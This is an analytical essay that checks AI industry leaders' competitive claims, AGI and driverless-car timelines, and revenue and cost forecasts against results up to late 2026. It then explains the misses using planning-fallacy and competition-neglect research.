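On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote to his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Greg Brockman replied that night that he thought OpenAI needed a major expansion and compared well with its rivals. By his count, there had been two major demonstrations of working systems in five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's program that played the video game Dota. He also believed OpenAI had the most "talent dense" team in the field.

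Brockman and Musk both saw OpenAI from the inside but reached opposite conclusions. Brockman was also asking for staff and hardware. Musk wanted to fold OpenAI into Tesla, which he thought was the only company with any hope of rivalling Google, though he put even Tesla's chance at small but not zero, according to an earlier post from OpenAI (2024).

On 26 December 2018, after he had left OpenAI, Musk wrote in an email that its probability of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately, and that several hundred million would not be enough. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the whole field for about a year from March 2023, so the forecast looks like one of the worst in the history of the industry if the condition is ignored.

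By its own account, OpenAI had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In March 2019 it announced a for-profit arm to attract much more. Its resources did change dramatically, so nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Musk was right that OpenAI needed much more money, as its founders had concluded in 2017. But his forecast of 0% was overprecise because it ruled out any surprise, such as a cheap research breakthrough, that could have proved him wrong.

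### Musk on xAI and its rivals

In July 2024 xAI began training a model on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Musk announced publicly on X that the cluster would produce the world's most powerful AI, by every metric, by December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk promises "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December"* (2024) interprets this as a reference to Grok 3. xAI was a young private company that depended on investors to pay for the chips.

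xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 (Booth, 2025), later than forecast. The forecast would have been wrong even if the model had arrived on time, because it said Grok 3 would be best by every metric, and Grok 3 did not set a record on the ECI.

xAI was much closer to the truth in July 2025 when, as Booth also reports, it called Grok 4 the smartest AI in the world. On Epoch's index Grok 4 was effectively tied with OpenAI's o3. OpenAI released GPT-5 the next month, and Artificial Analysis then ranked Grok 4 second, according to Investing.com's *Musk says Google has 'highest probability' of being AI leader for now*.

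That article's title refers to a more modest forecast. A month after xAI launched what it called the smartest AI in the world, Musk thought a rival, Google, was most likely to lead. Google took first place in November 2025 but held it for only 23 days. One outcome can't show whether he overestimated Google's chances, especially since he didn't give a probability.

Musk once advised his colleagues at OpenAI that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. But in September 2025 he wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic" (ChinaTechNews.com, *'I was clearly wrong'*, 2026). Less than ten months later, he called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI" and admitted his mistake (Zimmermann, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026).

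By then SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, had already sold shares to the public, so the admission could not deter buyers in that sale. There is no evidence that Musk waited for the sale to finish before making the admission.

He was claiming first place again within five weeks, on different terms. In August 2026 he described Grok 4.6 as "objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost". Terzo (2026), in *SpaceX Just Unveiled Grok 4.6. Musk Calls it "Objectively #1" In AI*, reports the evidence from Artificial Analysis, which scored the model at 61, in line with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok 4.6 was also much cheaper:

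| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | $2 | $6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 |

That makes it an excellent deal. But ranking models on three qualities at once is subjective, because someone has to decide how many points of intelligence a dollar is worth. A customer sorting millions of emails and a laboratory looking for a new drug would weight the qualities differently and could rank different models first.

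The same month, Musk told the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. This is compatible with what he told customers at the launch, where he picked a comparison that his product could win, because a model can be behind on capability and ahead on value for money. He also said publicly, in a September interview, that Grok was behind Anthropic's strongest model, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Elon Musk elismerte, hogy a Grok évekkel le van maradva az Anthropictól*.

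### Claude Mythos

The best-measured lead of 2026 belonged to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that most people could not use. In March, a data leak exposed a draft blog post about the model, then called Claude Capybara. Anthropic wrote that it was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", according to Fortune (2026). In the same passage, the company predicted the end of that lead, expecting an "upcoming wave" of models able to exploit software vulnerabilities, but it gave no date for the wave.

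The draft was meant for the public, including customers and people who defend computer networks. Anthropic was two months away from announcing its $65 billion funding round, so investors also had reason to read it, but they could not easily check the claim because Anthropic let only selected users try the model. Because the draft leaked, Anthropic probably did not time the news to suit the round.

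The claim that Mythos was "far ahead" described the present, which is easier to get right than a forecast, but Anthropic could compare Mythos only with models it was able to test. On 30 April, five weeks after the leak, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the institute's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%. These results make it hard to maintain that Mythos was still far ahead, though they don't establish that GPT-5.5 was better, because the error margins overlapped.

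OpenAI was presumably well advanced with GPT-5.5 when Anthropic wrote its draft. If so, Anthropic may have been right about every model it could see but still have misjudged its competition. A company can make this mistake without vanity or salesmanship, because it knows more about its own unreleased models than about its rivals'.

The institute then tested a later checkpoint of Mythos, a version saved after further training, and it did better, putting Anthropic in front again. The lead in cyber therefore changed within weeks, partly because the name Mythos covered more than one version of the model.

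Epoch AI found Mythos about seven months ahead of trend on benchmarks that test whether a model can exploit vulnerabilities. That figure compares Mythos with past progress, not with a rival. Suppose the best score on a test has been rising by two points a month and should reach 50 in April. A model that scores 64 that month is seven months ahead of the trend. If a rival's model also scores 64 in April, both are seven months ahead of the trend and neither company leads the other. Epoch's result is good evidence that cyber capabilities had jumped, but it doesn't show how long rivals would take to match Mythos.

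The cyber lead was not an overall lead either. OpenAI held first place on the ECI from December 2025 until 9 June 2026, but Anthropic had Mythos in house for at least the last eleven weeks of that time. The public index therefore left out a model that Anthropic considered a major advance. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, it took first place only narrowly, though an outsider who trusted the leaked draft might have expected a much larger lead.

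Other people did come to see Anthropic as the leader. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described OpenAI as "playing catch-up", mainly because of Claude's growing popularity. In July, Musk said that no company had released a model as good as "Mythos/Fable". His admission deserves more weight than most praise because he was selling a competing product. But he was judging released models in general, so his statement doesn't support the claim that Mythos was far ahead in cyber at the end of April.

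Anthropic's claim to a lead was plausible when it wrote the draft, but five weeks after the leak, that lead had disappeared on the institute's tests. Its prediction in the same passage that similar models would follow held up better.

### What twelve claims can show

Musk or his company xAI made half of the twelve claims in the table below. The claims are not a fair sample, so an error rate calculated from them would be misleading. Journalists quote bold statements more often than careful ones, and a bold statement becomes famous when it fails. The private claims became public because somebody leaked them or, in Musk's case, because his opponent in a lawsuit chose which emails to release. The table also leaves out companies that promised to lead and then disappeared.

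A failed claim also doesn't prove that the speaker was biased. When several evenly matched companies each predict that they will be first, most of them will be wrong even if they all reason well, and none of these speakers said how likely they were to come first.

Fundraising can't explain every mistake, because Zuckerberg did not need investors' money and Sernau was writing to colleagues. Optimism can't either, because Sernau ranked his own company too low. In several of the failures, the speaker paid too little attention to what a rival might do next. Altman did this with well-funded competitors in 2023, Zuckerberg with OpenAI in 2024 and Musk with Anthropic in 2025.

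| Speaker and date | Claim | Audience | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2018 | OpenAI has a 0% chance of relevance without far more resources | OpenAI's founders | Can't be scored: it got the resources |
| Anthropic, early 2023 | Builders of the best 2025/26 models will be out of reach | Investors | Wrong so far about rivals, mostly holding for newcomers |
| Sernau, April 2023 | Open source will eclipse OpenAI | Google staff | Wrong so far |
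| Altman, June 2023 | It is hopeless to compete with OpenAI | Indian founders and investors | Right about tiny teams, wrong about rich rivals |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 | Llama will be the most advanced from 2025 | Developers and shareholders | Wrong |
| Musk, July 2024 | xAI will have the best AI by every metric by December | Public | Wrong |
| Altman, early 2025 | OpenAI will stay ahead by less | Reddit users | Mostly right |
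| xAI, July 2025 | Grok 4 is the smartest AI in the world | Public | Too close to call, for about a month |
| Musk, August 2025 | Google is the likeliest leader for now | Public | Can't be scored: no probability given |
| Musk, September 2025 | Anthropic could never win | Public | Wrong, as he admitted |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Mythos is far ahead in cyber | Public (leaked draft) | Plausible at first, level with GPT-5.5 by 30 April |
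| Musk, August 2026 | Grok 4.6 is first on intelligence, speed and cost | Public | Depends on the weights |

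## How have their timelines and revenue forecasts turned out?

AI company leaders have given many dates for human-level AI and driverless cars, and most of the dates that have passed were too early. Revenue forecasts, however, have mostly been too low. Anthropic told investors in 2025 to expect at most $26 billion in revenue in 2026, and it had earned $33 billion by the end of September.

A forecast with a deadline can be wrong about timing or scope. A company that promises driverless taxis in ten cities by June may not reach all ten until December, or may have reached only one by June. People defending a forecast tend to point to whichever part came true, so it helps to judge timing and scope separately.

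### Musk on driverless cars and AGI

Elon Musk appears six times in Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a list of 44 failed forecasts by 30 people, and nobody else appears more than three times. Four of his six forecasts are about cars. He expected a Tesla to drive itself across the United States in 2017, and he expected hands-free driving and a million robotaxis by 2020. All three forecasts were wrong about both the deadline and the scope. In the fourth, he predicted a taxi service in Austin with nobody supervising the cars. Tesla launched the service on time, in June 2025, but with safety drivers on board.

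Musk was less wrong about the technology than about Tesla. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, though the service was tiny compared with the million robotaxis Musk had forecast.

The other two forecasts were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. In 2020 Musk expected AI "vastly smarter" than humans within five years, and he later expected AI smarter than any human in 2025. Neither happened by its deadline. He has since predicted AGI by the end of 2026, which is less than a month away. AI now beats almost every mathematician on some problems, but in Epoch AI's November trial none of six leading models did office tasks to the standard expected of an employee. If AGI has to cover ordinary jobs, this forecast will probably be wrong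 too.

The six failures overlap, so they are weaker evidence than six independent failures would be. A forecaster who wrongly expected hands-free driving in 2020 was bound to be wrong in expecting a million robotaxis that year too.

### Amodei on code

In March 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. The company had launched Claude Code, its tool for programmers, the month before, so he also had a product to sell.

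The first deadline passed in September 2025. According to Keenable, public estimates from major companies put the share of code written by AI at around 25–30%, though companies measure it differently. For the software industry as a whole, the forecast was badly wrong.

Amodei's forecast was much more accurate for his own company. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that by December 2025 Claude drafted about 90% of Anthropic's code, which human developers then checked and edited. Anthropic may have passed 90% before the deadline or a little after it. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the other leading AI companies too. That still isn't 90% of the world's code, because banks, hospitals and game studios also write code. The forecast of "essentially all" by March 2026 failed for the same reason.

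Amodei seems to have generalised from an unusual workplace. Anthropic's programmers get the newest models first, know how to use them and have strong reasons to do so. A bank with forty-year-old software and a compliance department will adopt AI more slowly, even if its model is just as good. Amodei was better placed to judge what the technology could do than how quickly other organisations would start using it.

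The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much of the work it does. If a programmer spends the morning deciding what to build, has Claude write it in ten minutes and spends the afternoon finding the mistakes, AI has written all of the code but done perhaps half of the job.

### Altman on agents, insights and research interns

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Keenable lists this forecast among the misses but acknowledges that, because Altman wrote "might", it could hardly be wrong.

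Companies did begin to use agents in 2025, with very uneven results. Kahn describes a system that the drug company Novo Nordisk built around Claude, which cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to 15 minutes or less. He also describes Claude running the vending machines at Anthropic's office, where it told staff to pay into an account that didn't exist, gave them all a 25% discount and stocked tungsten cubes. Altman's timing was about right, but only a few companies had changed much by the end of the year.

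That October he announced a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028, and he warned that OpenAI might completely fail to meet it. The first date has passed and the second hasn't, but it's hard to say whether OpenAI met the first goal. Its models have proved a famous conjecture, which would get a human intern hired immediately. But an intern also has to notice when an experiment has gone wrong and ask someone about it, and OpenAI set no public test for any of these abilities.

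Altman also predicted, in June 2025, that systems able to produce novel insights would probably arrive in 2026. He got the timing right but greatly underestimated the scope. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. That same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s related to the P versus NP problem.

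How extravagant a forecast sounds is a poor guide to whether it will come true, at least in subjects where computers can check the answers. An executive who had promised investors a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 would have sounded like a fraud. But in July 2025 the best model scored about 5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

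### Legg and Hassabis on AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said since 2011 that there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Demis Hassabis also puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%. It is too early to judge either forecast.

Keenable still counts Legg among the misses, because he had also said that AI might arrive much earlier, and it didn't. But his forecast was explicitly probabilistic, as the list's own notes say, so it isn't wrong just because an early date he thought unlikely has passed. What happens by 2028 won't settle whether Legg was right to say 50% either, since both outcomes are consistent with that estimate.

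When Legg first gave his forecast of 2028, DeepMind was a start-up that needed investors. Google bought the company in 2014 and has funded it since, and Legg has kept the same date. If he had chosen that date to impress investors, he would have had little reason to keep it for another decade.

| Forecast | Deadline | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: a million robotaxis in 2020 | Missed | Missed |
| Musk: unsupervised robotaxis in Austin in 2025 | Met | Missed, safety drivers on board |
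| Musk: AI smarter than any human in 2025 | Missed | Reached only in some fields, later |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Missed | Reached at Anthropic by December 2025 |
| Altman: agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Met | Partly met |
| Altman: novel insights in 2026 | Met | Exceeded |
| Altman: AI research intern by September 2026 | Arguable | No agreed test |
| Legg: 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Open | Open |
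| Hassabis: 50% chance of AGI by 2030 | Open | Open |

### Why lists of missed deadlines can't give an error rate

In 42 of Keenable's 44 misses, the forecaster expected something too soon. The two exceptions were Rodney Brooks, who thought the era of deep learning would end by 2020, and Hubert Dreyfus, who underrated chess computers in the 1960s. These misses are not by themselves proof that AI forecasters are nearly always too optimistic.

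Keenable collected only failed forecasts, but calculating an error rate also requires the total number of forecasts. Six misses would give Musk an error rate of 75% if he made eight dated forecasts about AI, but only 10% if he made sixty, and nobody has counted how many he made.

The 42-to-2 split is also misleading because a list of missed deadlines leaves out events that came earlier than predicted. If someone predicts that something will happen by 2020 and it doesn't, journalists can report the missed deadline, but if someone expects it in 2040 and it arrives in 2026, no deadline has been missed. Most people who thought that AI wouldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis in their lifetimes never gave a date.

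Keenable's list also favors the most confident of the recent forecasters, because it includes only deadlines that had passed by 28 August 2026. A forecast made in 2025 could qualify only if its deadline was about a year away or less, and the most confident people are the most willing to set such short deadlines. Forecasters who set later deadlines in 2025 may turn out to be just as wrong, but we won't know until the 2030s.

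### Forecasters who were not raising money

A fair comparison needs people who wrote down all their forecasts in advance. The research group AI Digest ran a survey of this kind, in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results. These are the median forecasts:

| Question | Level at the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
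| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue pace of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They were not raising money, but they were hardly neutral about AI, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. If enthusiasm about AI always made forecasts too high, this group's forecasts should have been too high on nearly every benchmark.

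Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true combined annualized revenue at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct figure, but it grew 4.8 times.

The median forecaster in the survey also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

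The State of AI Report has a longer record. It has graded 69 of its own forecasts, made from 2018 to 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% right, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The record isn't entirely disinterested, since the report grades itself and Benaich, one of its authors, is an investor. But it includes every forecast, so the hit rate counts the misses too. A 48% hit rate is respectable for predictions as specific as a particular takeover collapsing within twelve months, since most such events don't happen.

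Like company leaders, they were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. They also sometimes picked "the right trend and the wrong protagonist", and gave Apple as an example. People who aren't raising money can also expect things too soon or pick the wrong company.

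The two groups answered different questions, so we can't say which is more accurate. AI Digest took the median of hundreds of answers to precise questions about the coming year. Musk and Amodei each gave a single answer on a stage or in an interview, and we remember the striking answers.

### Do products run later than research?

Many of the well-known failed forecasts were about products and physical machines. Besides Musk's forecasts about cars, Keenable lists one by Lyft co-founder John Zimmer, who in 2016 expected most Lyft rides to be autonomous by 2021. Benchmark scores, by contrast, were close to or above forecasts.

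An obvious reason is that a model needs to solve a mathematics problem only once and can discard a thousand failed attempts first, while a self-driving car has to handle roadworks and children running after balls without crashing. Somebody also has to build the cars, insure them and persuade a city to allow them.

But there is little evidence for a general rule. In the State of AI Report's analysis of its 2018–2024 forecasts, those about products, adoption and company behaviour scored 75%, with half credit for partly correct forecasts, while those about research scored 63%. Hardware forecasts scored only 44%, but there were just eight of them, and some of the misses were about mergers and share prices rather than late hardware. Revenue is an even clearer exception, because customers bought AI products much faster than the survey's forecasters expected.

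A better dividing line may be whether a forecast requires AI to work everywhere or without supervision. Musk's forecast required cars that never needed a driver, and Amodei's required nearly all programmers to change how they work. Altman's forecast about novel insights required only one system to succeed somewhere. Anthropic's revenue didn't depend on AI working unsupervised, since customers will pay for a tool that drafts code even if someone has to check it.

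### Anthropic's revenue

Revenue forecasts are easier to check than forecasts of AI capability because both the forecast and the result are numbers. According to Kahn, Anthropic told investors in August 2025, while it was raising money at a valuation of $183 billion, that it could bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028. Its 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, so the $26 billion forecast meant growing nearly sixfold in a year.

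Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese article on the company's prospectus, gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic then reported $16.96 billion for the third quarter. The sum is:

16.286 + 16.96 = $33.246 billion

Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives the same total, rounded to $33.2 billion. With three months of the year left, Anthropic had beaten the top of its forecast, $26 billion, by 28%. It probably passed that figure in late August. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, Anthropic will finish the year at about $50 billion, nearly twice what it told investors.

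Kahn doesn't make clear whether the $26 billion was revenue for the whole year or a yearly pace that Anthropic would reach by December, but the forecast was too low either way. Third-quarter revenue amounts to a yearly pace of $68 billion, close to what Anthropic had hoped to earn in 2028.

In 2025, Anthropic expected its annualized revenue to reach nearly $10 billion by the end of the year. The $30.4 billion total in the AI Digest survey, minus the roughly $20 billion that OpenAI reported, leaves about $10 billion for Anthropic and xAI together. The forecast was therefore roughly right, though Anthropic made it shortly before the year ended.

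Anthropic had also projected that it would break even in 2028. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz notes that its cash flow for the first half was positive by $3.9 billion. That looks like two years early, but it may not last. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter and spending commitments of $895.4 billion, most of it for computing. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity it had bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year ones. (The far larger net loss of $23.3 billion comes mostly from an accounting charge, because Anthropic's convertible notes became more valuable.)

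### OpenAI's revenue

A few weeks after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI was telling investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion by 2024, Reuters reported (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022). By August 2023 it was earning around $80 million a month, according to Fortune (2023). At that rate, it would take less than three months to earn what it had forecast for the whole year.

Techzine's *OpenAI reaches €1.45 billion annual revenue* puts the 2023 result at $1.6 billion. That can only be an annualized rate reached in December. OpenAI was making $80 million a month in August, so it would have had to triple its sales immediately to take in that much during 2023. The $200 million forecast was far too low on any reading, but comparing it with $1.6 billion overstates the error.

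The next forecasts were closer. In September 2024, OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion that year and $11.6 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2024). Its 2025 revenue was $13.1 billion, 13% more than forecast. It beat a later, higher forecast by only $100 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

OpenAI expected $30 billion in revenue for 2026. It took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives $6.7 billion for the second quarter and $10 billion for the third. That makes $22.4 billion in nine months, leaving $7.6 billion to reach the forecast. OpenAI should beat this forecast too unless revenue in the fourth quarter falls about 25% from the third.

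This result is surprising because OpenAI fell short of several monthly sales targets early in the year, after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It also missed its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI is 'strongly positioned,' says Wedbush's Dan Ives*, puts the number at about 900 million in February. A company may set high internal targets to make its staff work harder, and give investors a lower number that it is confident of beating. An outsider who sees only one of the two could think OpenAI is more optimistic or more cautious than it is.

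Even a figure for current revenue can be wrong during a funding round. In late September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that it was $50 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, collects conflicting accounts of where the $70 billion figure came from. In one, OpenAI had indicated it to investors. In another, an investor calculated it after the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that annualized revenue had grown by 70% since the end of June. Applying 70% growth to the $40 billion reported for mid-August gives $68 billion, so someone may have used the mid-August figure instead of the one for the end of June.

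OpenAI now forecasts a revenue pace of at least $70 billion by the end of December. Revenue would have to grow by 40% in three months, well below the 70% that Friar gave for the previous three. The outcome is not yet known.

### OpenAI's costs

OpenAI has been much worse at forecasting what it will spend. The Decoder gives three successive forecasts of its cash flow, in billions of dollars:

| Year | Forecast in early 2025 | Forecast in autumn 2025 | Forecast in early 2026 |
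|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 (result) |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 |

In early 2025 OpenAI expected to take in $7 billion more than it spent over these six years. A year later it expected to spend $187 billion more than it took in. Its forecast of a good year in 2030 hardly changed, even though its forecasts for every year from 2026 to 2029 got much worse. There may be a good explanation, since OpenAI had also raised its revenue forecasts by about 27%, but the pattern is reason for suspicion.

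Much of the change came from OpenAI's decision to train bigger models and buy more computing power, not from a mistake. The miss on *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, is harder to excuse. OpenAI aimed for 46% in 2025 and got 33%. According to The Decoder, demand was higher than expected and OpenAI had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice.

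Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026 may have a similar cause, since its revenue had far exceeded its forecast. If so, both companies lost money partly because they had underestimated demand for their products, and their losses alone don't show that their forecasts were too optimistic.

OpenAI's operating loss rose from $8.78 billion in 2024 to $20.92 billion in 2025, according to RTTNews. The company had forecast a loss of $5 billion for 2024, but that figure left out pay in shares, so it can't be compared directly with the reported loss. In the third quarter of 2026, its adjusted operating loss grew to $10.9 billion, though more slowly than its revenue.

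The most ambitious forecasts are for years that haven't happened yet. OpenAI expects revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030 (Fortune, 2026), which would require growth of about 85% a year for five years. It expects operating losses of about $74 billion in 2028 and a profit by 2030 (Smith, 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*). It also expects to sell $102 billion of advertising in 2030, although it only began testing adverts in February 2026. A columnist in The Information advised the company to stop giving investors such long-range forecasts because nobody could take them seriously. OpenAI's good record at forecasting one year ahead is little help in judging its long-range forecasts, since its cash forecasts for 2028 changed by $74 billion within a year.

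### Which forecasts were too high and which too low?

| Kind of forecast | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|
| Dates for AGI and driverless cars | Too early, where the date has passed |
| Adoption of AI across whole industries | Too early |
| Benchmark scores one year ahead (outsiders) | About right, or too low |
| Mathematical research in 2026 | Too low |
| Revenue one or two years ahead | Too low |
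| OpenAI's spending | Too low |
| ChatGPT users by the end of 2025 | Slightly too high |

Founders set dates too early and forecast too little spending, but they didn't forecast too much revenue, even though investors care most about revenue forecasts and Anthropic gave its forecast in the middle of a funding round. If founders were simply optimistic about everything, they would have made all three errors.

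One explanation is that companies deliberately give investors forecasts they can beat, because they'll need to raise money from them again. This probably accounts for some of the error, but the 421 outside forecasters had no reason to hold back, and their forecasts were too low by even more. Most people find it hard to believe that something that has just tripled will grow fivefold next year, and people at the companies seem to find it hard too.

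These forecasts also come from two companies that succeeded, OpenAI and Anthropic. A start-up that forecast $1 billion in revenue and earned $10 million doesn't file a prospectus, so we seldom find out how wrong it was. The record shows that OpenAI and Anthropic underestimated their growth, but we can't infer from it that AI start-ups generally do.

A company whose revenue forecasts are too low can still overestimate its rank, because it may underestimate how fast the whole market will grow while overestimating its own share. OpenAI beat its revenue forecast for 2025, but in the second quarter of 2026 its revenue fell behind Anthropic's for the first time. Accounting explains part of the gap, because Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. But OpenAI was also missing its monthly sales targets and losing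 customers to Anthropic.

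## Why do people misjudge a race they are taking part in?

A company that forecasts its lead has to predict how fast both it and its rivals will move. People tend to expect their own projects to finish sooner than similar projects usually do, an error known as the *planning fallacy*. In competitions, they also tend to judge their chances by their own strengths and give too little weight to their rivals, which economists call *competition neglect*. But an AI company can overrate its lead even without bias, because it can't see its rivals' unreleased models.

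### The planning fallacy

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes two ways to predict how long a project will take. The *internal approach* starts from the project's details, such as what has to happen and what might go wrong. The *external approach* asks how long similar projects have usually taken. People rely mainly on the internal approach, even if they know how late their past projects were. They often underestimate times and costs, even when doing so gets them into trouble.

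The internal approach makes a plan look safer than it is because small risks add up. Suppose an AI company's plan for a new model has ten steps, from the delivery of chips to the final safety tests, and each has a 95% chance of finishing on time. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one delay is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

A manager who checks a plan step by step will find no step that looks likely to fail. People who add slack seldom add enough, because they stay too close to the date they first thought of.

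Kahneman and Tversky also argue that knowing a project in detail, or being deeply involved in it, makes it seem unique, so other projects seem irrelevant. A founder both knows the company in detail and is deeply involved in it.

The external approach needs past cases, and sometimes there are hardly any. One example is predicting when a cure for leukemia will be found. Nobody has built AGI either, so a forecaster can't look up how long it usually takes. But a company that promises a new model by December can check how late its previous models were.

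### Students and their deadlines

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses to predict when they would hand them in. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. On average, the students took 64% longer than they had predicted. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had given for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could.

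Two further studies asked students about ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle:

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% | Not asked |
| Coursework, second study | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% | 74% |
| Other tasks, second study | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% | 70% |
| Coursework, third study | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% | 84% |

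The averages understate the delays because they leave out people who hadn't finished when the researchers stopped checking, including four of the thesis students.

The students seem to have believed their predictions. In the second study, the researchers told some students that their predictions would be compared with the results, and this group was just as optimistic as the others. A wrong date is therefore weak evidence that a founder is exaggerating, because people get dates wrong even when they have nothing to sell.

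In the third study, students thought aloud while making their predictions. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task, 7% were about past experiences, good or bad, and only 3% were about problems that might come up. When the researchers asked about an earlier task that had run late, the students tended to blame something temporary and outside their control. An AI company can do the same if its chips arrive late one year and a training run crashes the next, since neither event seems relevant to its forecast for the third year.

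Students who mentioned the past without prompting did not make significantly more accurate predictions. In a fourth study, Buehler and colleagues instructed some students to connect their past experiences with their predictions, and the optimistic bias disappeared among them. Remembering earlier delays may not be enough if people don't use them to adjust their predictions.

*Backward planning*, a paper on ways to reduce this bias, reports that researchers have since found it in many personal, academic and work-related tasks. Companies usually plan in groups, which may make the bias worse. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes two studies in which groups of business students were even more optimistic about finishing times than individual students.

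An optimistic schedule doesn't by itself make a company overestimate its lead, because the company might be equally optimistic about its rival. But in the fifth study by Buehler and colleagues, people who predicted when somebody else would finish a task expected it to take longer than it did.

In a race, the two errors would add up. Suppose two companies will each need nine months to build their next model. If one expects to need six months and thinks its rival will need ten, it predicts a four-month lead where there will be none. If it had predicted six months for both, it would have correctly predicted no lead, even though it got the dates wrong. But the observers in the study were not competing with the people they judged, so we can only guess that rival companies make both errors.

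### Who enters a crowded market?

*Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on competition neglect. Each player starts with $10 and decides whether to enter a market, without knowing what the others will do. Players know in advance how many entrants can win. If four can win, the best four entrants win $20, $15, $10 and $5, and every other entrant loses $10. Anyone who stays out keeps their $10.

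The winners gain $50 in total. With nine entrants in a market for four, the five losers lose $50 in total, so the group breaks even. With a tenth entrant, the group loses money.

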